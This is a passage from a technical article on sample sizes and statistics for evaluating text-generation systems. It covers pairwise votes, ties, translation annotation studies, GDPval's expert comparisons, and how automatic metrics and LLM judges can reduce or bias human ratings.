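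The published margins don't support Lee's argument that a curated set of prompts separates models better than users' own prompts. Compared with Chatbot Arena, the curated benchmark MT-Bench had a slightly lower median winning share, at 78.5 per cent of votes, and smaller margins between the closest pairs. Lee also found that preferences vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, but this doesn't change the number of votes needed when each prompt gets one vote. The variance of each vote is p(1−p), where p is the probability that it favours A, whether everyone prefers A on 55 per cent of prompts or 55 per cent of people prefer A on every prompt.

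### What ties cost

Annotators often see no difference between two outputs. Researchers usually drop these ties and apply the formula to the decisive votes. If the formula gives n decisive votes and a share t of all votes are ties, the study needs n/(1−t) votes in total. For example, the shorter formula gives 785 decisive votes to detect a win rate of 55 per cent among them, so with 20 per cent ties the study needs 785/0.8 ≈ 981 votes.

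Counting each tie as half a win gives the same number. The win rate falls from 0.55 to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.54, which is harder to distinguish from 0.5. But ties add almost no variance, so the variance of a vote falls from 0.25 to about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and n = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.04² ≈ 981.

Removing the tie option increases the number of votes needed. If annotators who see no difference guess at random, the win rate is still 0.54, but the variance goes back to 0.25 and the study needs 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.04² ≈ 1,227 votes. The increase is smaller if their guesses reflect a faint preference.

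Lee found that ties are most common in close comparisons, which already need many votes, so a planner should estimate the tie rate t from systems of similar quality. Researchers who drop ties should report how many there were. If 90 per cent of votes are ties and A wins 55 per cent of the rest, then 5.5 per cent of all votes favour A and 4.5 per cent favour B.

### Converting points into win rates

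To compare votes with scores, suppose that annotators privately score both outputs and vote for the higher one. If the difference between the two scores is normally distributed with mean δ and standard deviation s, A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

p = Φ(δ/s), where s = σ√(2(1−ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same input. With σ = 20 and ρ = 0, s is 28.3, and a true difference of 2 points becomes a win rate of Φ(2/28.3) = 52.8 per cent. The table uses the same σ and ρ, with power 0.80. The last column is 2 × 20² × 7.85 / δ², computed before rounding δ:

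| Win rate | Equivalent difference δ | Inputs needed with votes | Inputs needed with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10.9 points | 85 | 53 |
| 60% | 7.2 points | 194 | 122 |
| 55% | 3.6 points | 783 | 497 |
| 52% | 1.4 points | 4,900 | 3,120 |
| 51% | 0.7 points | 19,600 | 12,500 |

When two systems are close in quality, comparing them by votes takes π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many inputs as comparing them by scores, because a vote records which output was better but not by how much. But each input needs one vote or two scores, so voting takes 1.57/2 ≈ 79 per cent as many judgements, though each vote requires reading two outputs.

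Votes need fewer inputs than separate scores if seeing both outputs makes annotators consistent enough to reduce s by more than 20 per cent while δ stays the same, since √(2/π) = 0.80. Zouhar and colleagues argue that showing translations together should improve judgements, because finding a mistake in one helps annotators find mistakes in another, and seeing several possible translations helps them assess each one objectively.

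The conversion also shows why win rates from different groups of annotators aren't comparable. If careful annotators have half the s of careless ones, the same 2-point difference gives a win rate of Φ(2/14.1) = 55.6 per cent among the careful annotators and 52.8 per cent among the careless ones.

### Marking errors or just choosing

To test direct comparison, Song and colleagues had professional translators judge the same WMT 2023 news translations in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or compared two side by side and said which was better or much better, or that they were about the same.

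For both Chinese–English and English–German, the researchers chose five pairs of systems that an automatic metric rated as close. One pair contained the metric's top two systems, two had very similar wording, and two had less similar wording. The same three translators judged each translation in every condition. The researchers excluded segments from one annotator who marked far more errors than the others, leaving 220 Chinese–English and 104 English–German segments.

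| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per output | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |
| Pairs separated at p < 0.05 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

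Choosing between outputs without marking errors separated the most pairs. But the p-values look one-sided, because two systems with almost identical average penalties (0.43 and 0.44) have a p-value of 0.448. At a stricter threshold of 0.025, the three methods separate 4, 6 and 6 pairs. Ten pairs are too few to show that either side-by-side method is more sensitive than the other.

The saving in time is a stronger argument for simple choices. If each output takes 60 per cent less time, annotators can judge 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many in the same hours. In another version of the paper, Song and colleagues put the saving at about a third of the cost, which would let annotators judge 1.5 times as many outputs for the same cost.

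Song and colleagues warn that simple choices can miss subtle differences because so many end in ties. For one pair of English–German systems, 37 per cent of the choices were ties, and the rest favoured the system that did worse when annotators marked errors, though that reversal was not significant. For the two Chinese–English pairs whose translations were similarly worded, the choices showed clear differences (p below 0.001) where marking errors one translation at a time had shown none.

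Seeing translations together also changed which errors annotators marked. In Chinese–English, the total number of errors fell from 13,275 to 9,779, but major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Annotators had reclassified some terminology and style errors as accuracy errors. A check of 50 segments also found many accuracy errors that they had not marked before. The passage of time may explain some of the change, because the annotators did the single-translation work in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

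### 1,980 expert votes on 220 tasks

Votes are expensive when experts have to study long outputs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on work from 44 occupations. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks. Three experts in the relevant occupation compared each output with a professional's work, without being told which was which. That makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 votes per model.

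A comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers put an expert's first review of a task at 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages. If every vote cost that much, evaluating one model with 1,980 votes would cost about $170,000.

If all 1,980 votes were independent, the study could detect a win rate of 0.5 + 1.401/√1,980 = 53.1 per cent with power 0.80. But the nine votes on each task share an assignment and the same professional's work. Experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation of 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42 between two votes on the same output if votes are evenly split and there are no ties.

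For each vote, there are two others on the same output and six on the model's other outputs for that task. Votes on the same output have a correlation of 0.42. If votes on different outputs were uncorrelated, the variance would be 1 + 2 × 0.42 = 1.84 times what it would be if all votes were independent. If votes on different outputs also had a correlation of 0.42, it would be 1 + 8 × 0.42 = 4.36 times as large. The 1,980 votes are therefore equivalent to between 1,980/4.36 ≈ 454 and 1,980/1.84 ≈ 1,076 independent votes, and the minimum detectable win rate is between 54.3 and 56.6 per cent.

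Judging more tasks would have been a better use of the experts' time. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks. One vote on each would require two thirds as many votes and could detect a win rate of 0.5 + 1.401/√1,320 = 53.9 per cent.

The design is less efficient for ranking two models. When both have win rates near 50 per cent against the professionals, comparing those rates takes about four times as many votes in total as comparing the models directly, because each model gets only half of the votes and the difference between the rates contains the sampling error of both. GPT-5 won 39.0 per cent of its comparisons and the older o3 won 35.2 per cent. Even with 1,980 independent votes per model, the minimum detectable gap would be 2.802 × √((0.390 × 0.610 + 0.352 × 0.648)/1,980) = 4.3 points, more than the 3.8 observed. Using the same tasks for both models may cancel some of the error.

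Ties also complicate the results. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the benchmark's public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties. Neither should be compared with 50 per cent, because if 20 per cent of votes were ties, a model as good as the professionals would have 40 per cent wins and 60 per cent wins plus ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. It lost the other 52.4 per cent, so it was behind the professionals however many of the rest were ties.

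### What a vote leaves out

A narrow win and a large one both count as one vote, so the system with more votes may have the lower average quality. Suppose A is 1 point better than B on 60 per cent of inputs and 10 points worse on the rest. A wins 60 per cent of the votes, but its mean score is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points lower. This matters most when rare errors do serious harm, as in medical or legal translation.

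A win rate counts every loss equally, however bad the losing output was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. They most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In about 29 per cent of ratings they called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent for catastrophic, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23 per cent, the new reviewer preferred GPT-5's version.

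Votes don't record the reason for a preference either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to justify their choices, then grouped the explanations. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The researchers then told GPT-5 to check its documents for layout problems, among other things, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

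## Adding automatic scores to human judgements: how many can be saved

An automatic metric can reduce the number of human judgements a study needs, even if it is too biased to replace them. Annotators score a random sample of a system's outputs, and the metric scores all the outputs. The metric's scores then show whether the sample happened to contain unusually good or bad outputs.

Suppose a system translates 10,000 sentences and annotators score 100 of the translations, giving them an average of 72. The metric averages 63 on those 100 but 60 on all 10,000, so the sampled translations are probably better than the system's average. If annotator scores rise by half a point for each extra metric point, the corrected estimate is 72 − 0.5 × (63 − 60) = 70.5.

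The correction doesn't bias the estimate, because a random sample is as likely to need correcting upwards as downwards. A useless metric can't bias it either, since it is unrelated to the human scores and so the best correction is zero.

### Deriving the saving

Statisticians call this method control variates. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied it to generated text. Each judged output has a human judgement y and a metric score g, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all the system's outputs. The estimate is the average of y − ag over the n judged outputs, where a is the size of the correction.

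Let ρ be the correlation between the metric and segment quality (not, as in the paired design, between two systems' scores). Annotator noise is unrelated to the metric, so the covariance of y and g is ρσ_q, and each term has variance

σ_q² + σ_e² − 2aρσ_q + a² = σ_q²(1−ρ²) + σ_e² + (a − ρσ_q)²

The last square disappears when a = ρσ_q. Without the metric, the variance would be σ_q² + σ_e². Dividing that by what is left, and writing γ for σ_e²/σ_q², gives the efficiency:

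efficiency = (1+γ) / (1−ρ²+γ)

An efficiency of 1.25 means that 100 judgements with the metric are as precise as 125 without it. Even a perfect metric (ρ = 1) has an efficiency of only (1+γ)/γ, because it can't predict an annotator's noise. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance.

The metric has to score many more outputs than the annotators do. If it scores only the 100 outputs they judged, nobody can tell whether those outputs are typical, so the metric saves no human judgements.

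### Small savings on real data

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 crowd judgements of news summaries and answers to web questions. It reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7 to 13 per cent.

One reason was poor metrics. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, correlated at only 0.31 with human judgements of one question-answering system. Of the 1,100 different answers that annotators accepted as correct, 815 had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. A correct definition of "onomatopoeia" scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference.

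The other reason was noise. Across the questions put to annotators, γ ranged from 0.36 to 1.23, so even a perfect metric could have reached an efficiency of only 1.8 to 3.8, depending on the question. Chaganty and colleagues report a higher range, 2.38 to 7.25, but their "perfect metric" was the average of the same two or three human ratings it was supposed to predict, so it shared the annotators' errors.

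Asking workers to correct a summary instead of rating its overall quality reduced γ from 1.00 to 0.36. For one summariser, this raised efficiency from 1.06 to 1.15, but the price per summary rose from about $0.15 to $0.40. Correction is worth the higher price only if it also separates systems much better than ratings do.

Wei and colleagues applied the same formula to translation. It is easier to use with the share of the judgement variance that comes from segment quality, w = 1/(1+γ), because the efficiency is then 1/(1 − wρ²). The table adds two datasets whose variances appeared earlier:

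| Judgements | Segment-quality share w | Efficiency at ρ = 1 | at ρ = 0.7 | at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 crowd | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Professionals, Chinese–English | 9.8% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Professionals, English–German | 53.4% | 2.15 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| WMT 2019 crowd | 44.7% | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| SummEval experts | 76% | 4.15 | 1.59 | 1.23 |

(The professionals rated WMT 2020 translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. The SummEval row leaves out the variance between systems.)

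The figures for professionals differ from those Wei and colleagues printed, which don't follow from their own variances. For English–German they give an efficiency of 4.33 at ρ = 1, where the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.534) = 2.15. At ρ = 0.2 they give 2.94, although the efficiency can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.2²) = 1.04 even without annotator noise. The corrected figures strengthen their conclusion that a metric can't supply the twofold or larger gain that most close comparisons need.

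The SummEval figures are probably too high, because the experts revised their ratings after seeing one another's. Before that revision, the estimated noise variance was 0.175, and with that much noise even a perfect metric would reach an efficiency of only 0.356/0.175 = 2.0.

For the 2019 crowd, a metric with ρ = 0.5 would lower the number of judgements needed to detect a one-point difference from 21,600 to 21,600/1.126 ≈ 19,200 per system, a saving of about 11 per cent, compared with 18 per cent from early stopping. A perfect metric would lower it to about 11,900. Scoring both systems on the same sentences has the same limit, because both methods remove segment-quality variance and leave annotator noise. Their savings therefore overlap, and a planner can't multiply them. In a paired study, the metric helps only if it predicts the difference in quality between the two systems' translations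 of a sentence.

Sorting outputs into bins by metric score and having annotators judge an equal number from each bin doesn't avoid the limit either, because it is a special case of control variates, as Wei and colleagues point out.

### 65 expert reviews in place of 200

The automatic judge is now often a language model. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) worked out how many expert ratings a study needs when a model rates all N items and experts rate a random sample of n. Let n* be the number of expert ratings that an ordinary power analysis requires, and R² the share of the variance in expert ratings that the model's ratings predict.

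The predictable part of the variance, R²σ², averages out over all N items. The rest averages out over only the n items that experts rate. To match the precision of n* expert ratings, the study needs

R²σ²/N + (1−R²)σ²/n = σ²/n*

and therefore

n = n*(1−R²) / (1 − R²n*/N)

In Kim's example, n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, so n = 200 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.07) = 64.5, or 65 expert ratings. With 10,000 model ratings, the study would still need 61 expert ratings, and no number of model ratings can bring n below n*(1−R²) = 60. A team that collects 100 expert ratings needs only 350 model ratings, because 0.7/350 + 0.3/100 = 1/200.

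This floor agrees with the control-variates formula. R² is the squared correlation between the model's rating and a single expert's rating, so noise in the expert's rating lowers it:

R² = ρ²σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) = ρ²/(1+γ)

Substituting this into n*/n = 1/(1−R²) gives (1+γ)/(1−ρ²+γ) again. A model that predicted segment quality perfectly would have R² = 1/(1+γ), and the number of human judgements needed would be n* times the noise share of the variance. For the WMT 2021 crowd, R² can't exceed 0.231, so even with a perfect model, 200 × 0.769 ≈ 154 of 200 human judgements would still be needed. Kim's R² of 0.7 is possible only if noise makes up no more than 30 per cent of the variance.

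Kim's formula covers one expert per item. Averaging several experts' ratings of the same item would raise R², but the extra ratings cost money. With T ratings in total and K per item, the variance with a metric is close to (Kσ_q²(1−ρ²) + σ_e²)/T when the metric scores very many items. This variance still grows with K unless the metric is perfect, so one rating per item remains the best choice when items cost nothing.

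Experts can also concentrate on the kinds of item that the model judges badly. Kim considers 1,000 items, half with an R² of 0.8 and half with 0.3. Matching 200 expert ratings takes 94 if experts rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, and 102 if they sample both halves at the same rate. The saving is modest, and ranges from about 2 to 12.9 per cent in Kim's other examples.

### When the pilot makes the judge look too good

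The planner has to estimate R² from a pilot, and Kim warns that an overestimate leaves the study with too few expert ratings. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 expert ratings are worth 1/(0.5/2,000 + 0.5/65) ≈ 126 ratings instead of the planned 200. The minimum detectable difference is then √(200/126) ≈ 1.26 times as large as planned.

Small pilots are likely to misestimate R². With 50 items and a true R² of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated R² is about 2 × 0.707 × 0.5/√50 = 0.10. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R² or checking a range of values. In this example, planning with 0.5 would require 106 expert ratings. An overestimate in the pilot doesn't bias the final scores, and a confidence interval computed from the study's own data will have the correct width.

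A pilot that pools several systems can mislead more seriously. In SummEval, differences between the 17 systems account for 0.158/0.514 = 31 per cent of the variance in expert ratings. An automatic judge that recognised each system and gave all its summaries that system's correct average would have a pooled R² of 0.31. But its scores would be constant within each system, so its R² there would be zero and it would save no expert ratings. The R² in the formula must therefore be calculated from one system's outputs at a time.

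### 10,000 ratings from a metric that is right 70 per cent of the time

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, promise a larger saving with a much weaker judge. In their setting, each output is either adequate or inadequate, and a system's score is its percentage of adequate outputs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 5,000 human ratings per system, or 2,500 human ratings plus 10,000 from a metric with 70 per cent accuracy.

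This calculation requires the researcher to know the metric's error rates. If a share x of outputs is adequate, the metric accepts 0.7x + 0.3(1−x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, so a true difference of 2 points appears as 0.8 points in its ratings. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference, each automatic rating provides about as much information as 0.4² = 0.16 human ratings when x is near one half. The 10,000 automatic ratings are therefore equivalent to 1,600 human ones, which brings the total to 4,100. With that many, the smallest detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/4,100) = 2.2 points, close to the published figure.

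If the researcher has to estimate the error rates from the same 2,500 human ratings, most of the saving disappears. The metric then has an R² of 0.16, so however many automatic ratings the study adds, the 2,500 human ratings are worth at most 2,500/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 2,980 human ratings alone.

The sample sizes also assume a power of only about 0.50, because von Däniken and colleagues call a difference measurable if it would be just significant when every count equals its expected value. A power of 0.80 would require 5,000 × (2.802/1.96)² ≈ 10,200 human ratings instead of 5,000.

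Their tests on real data show that a weak metric adds little. For three English–German systems from WMT 2021, they counted a translation as adequate if professionals had found no errors in it. With 527 human ratings per system, two of the three pairs differed significantly. With 100 human ratings and 1,000 from the metric BLEURT, which was right about 60 per cent of the time, no pair did. Even this smaller study relied on more than 100 human ratings, because the researchers estimated the metric's error rates from all 527. They calculated that even a billion ratings from the weaker metric SacreBLEU wouldn't have helped, since 527 human ratings left its error rates too uncertain.

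The metrics' error rates also differed from one translation system to another, so researchers can't safely reuse rates from an earlier evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise includes a judge's true- and false-positive rates in its estimate, and allows the judge's performance to vary between kinds of output.

### Judges that favour one system

According to *Metric Match* (2026), the known biases of language-model judges include favouring answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers. These biases can affect the ranking because they help some systems more than others.

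Control variates correct an automatic judge's favouritism towards one system if each system has its own human ratings. Suppose the judge gives every output of system A an extra 5 points. The correction compares the judge's average on A's human-rated outputs with its average on all of A's outputs. Both are 5 points too high, so the bias cancels. The bias remains if the researcher calibrates the judge on system B and applies the result to A.

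Removing a known bias by rule is riskier, because the judge's preference may be partly right. In SummEval, a summary's length correlates at 0.79 with its human score. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing a judge's preference for length made the judge worse at identifying the best summaries there. The correction helped only where human raters didn't share the judge's preference.

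Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets those 80 right and 10 more. If the judge marks them against its own answers, it penalises each system for every question the system gets right and the judge gets wrong. A scores 95 and B scores 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

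A judge that usually agrees with humans can still rank two systems in the wrong order. If it agrees with humans on 85 per cent of outputs, its score for a system can be up to 15 points too high or too low, so in the worst case it could reverse a true difference of almost 30 points. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any human judgements after its scores are corrected. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time and a judge approves 90 per cent of its answers at random. The judge and humans will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of answers, but the judge saves no human judgements because its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs.

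Dorner and colleagues also proved that when a judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated system is at its task, R² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human ratings. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when a judge evaluated a weaker model. This limit is separate from the one set by annotator noise, and it matters most for new systems that may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, as it may be for some translation errors.

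### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Some researchers want to stop collecting human ratings once a model agrees with people well enough. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test for this decision. Earlier tests required the same annotators to rate every item, which is rare in crowd studies. The AltRA-Test needs only several ratings of each item, not the annotators' identities.

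The test resamples the items many times. For each sampled item, it draws three human ratings, then replaces one with the model's. It compares Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, for the all-human and mixed panels. The model passes if it raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by significantly less than 10 per cent, at the 5 per cent level.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough. On SummEval, human ratings had an alpha of 0.60, so a model was allowed to lower it by at most 0.04, a tenth of the gap between 0.60 and 1. Eight of the 11 models exceeded that limit with the default prompt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65.

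One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test could be checked against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as human annotators, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is less informative when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, even a model answering at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that.

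Passing the test also doesn't mean that a model can rank two close systems. Suppose a model is as noisy as the 2019 translation crowd but gives one of two systems 2 extra points. Two people's scores for the same translation have an expected squared difference of 2 × 458.8 = 917.6. Replacing one of three annotators with the model affects two of the three pairs, and only for half of the translations, so the average squared difference rises by 2/3 × 1/2 × 2² = 1.3, or about 0.15 per cent, far below the 10 per cent the test allows. But if the favoured system is actually worse by less than 2 points, the bias would reverse the ranking, however many outputs the model rated.

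Kim objects that researchers usually discard their human ratings after a model has passed such a check. If those ratings covered 100 randomly chosen outputs from each system, researchers could instead use them to correct the model's scores, and would at least be able to detect a large bias towards one system.
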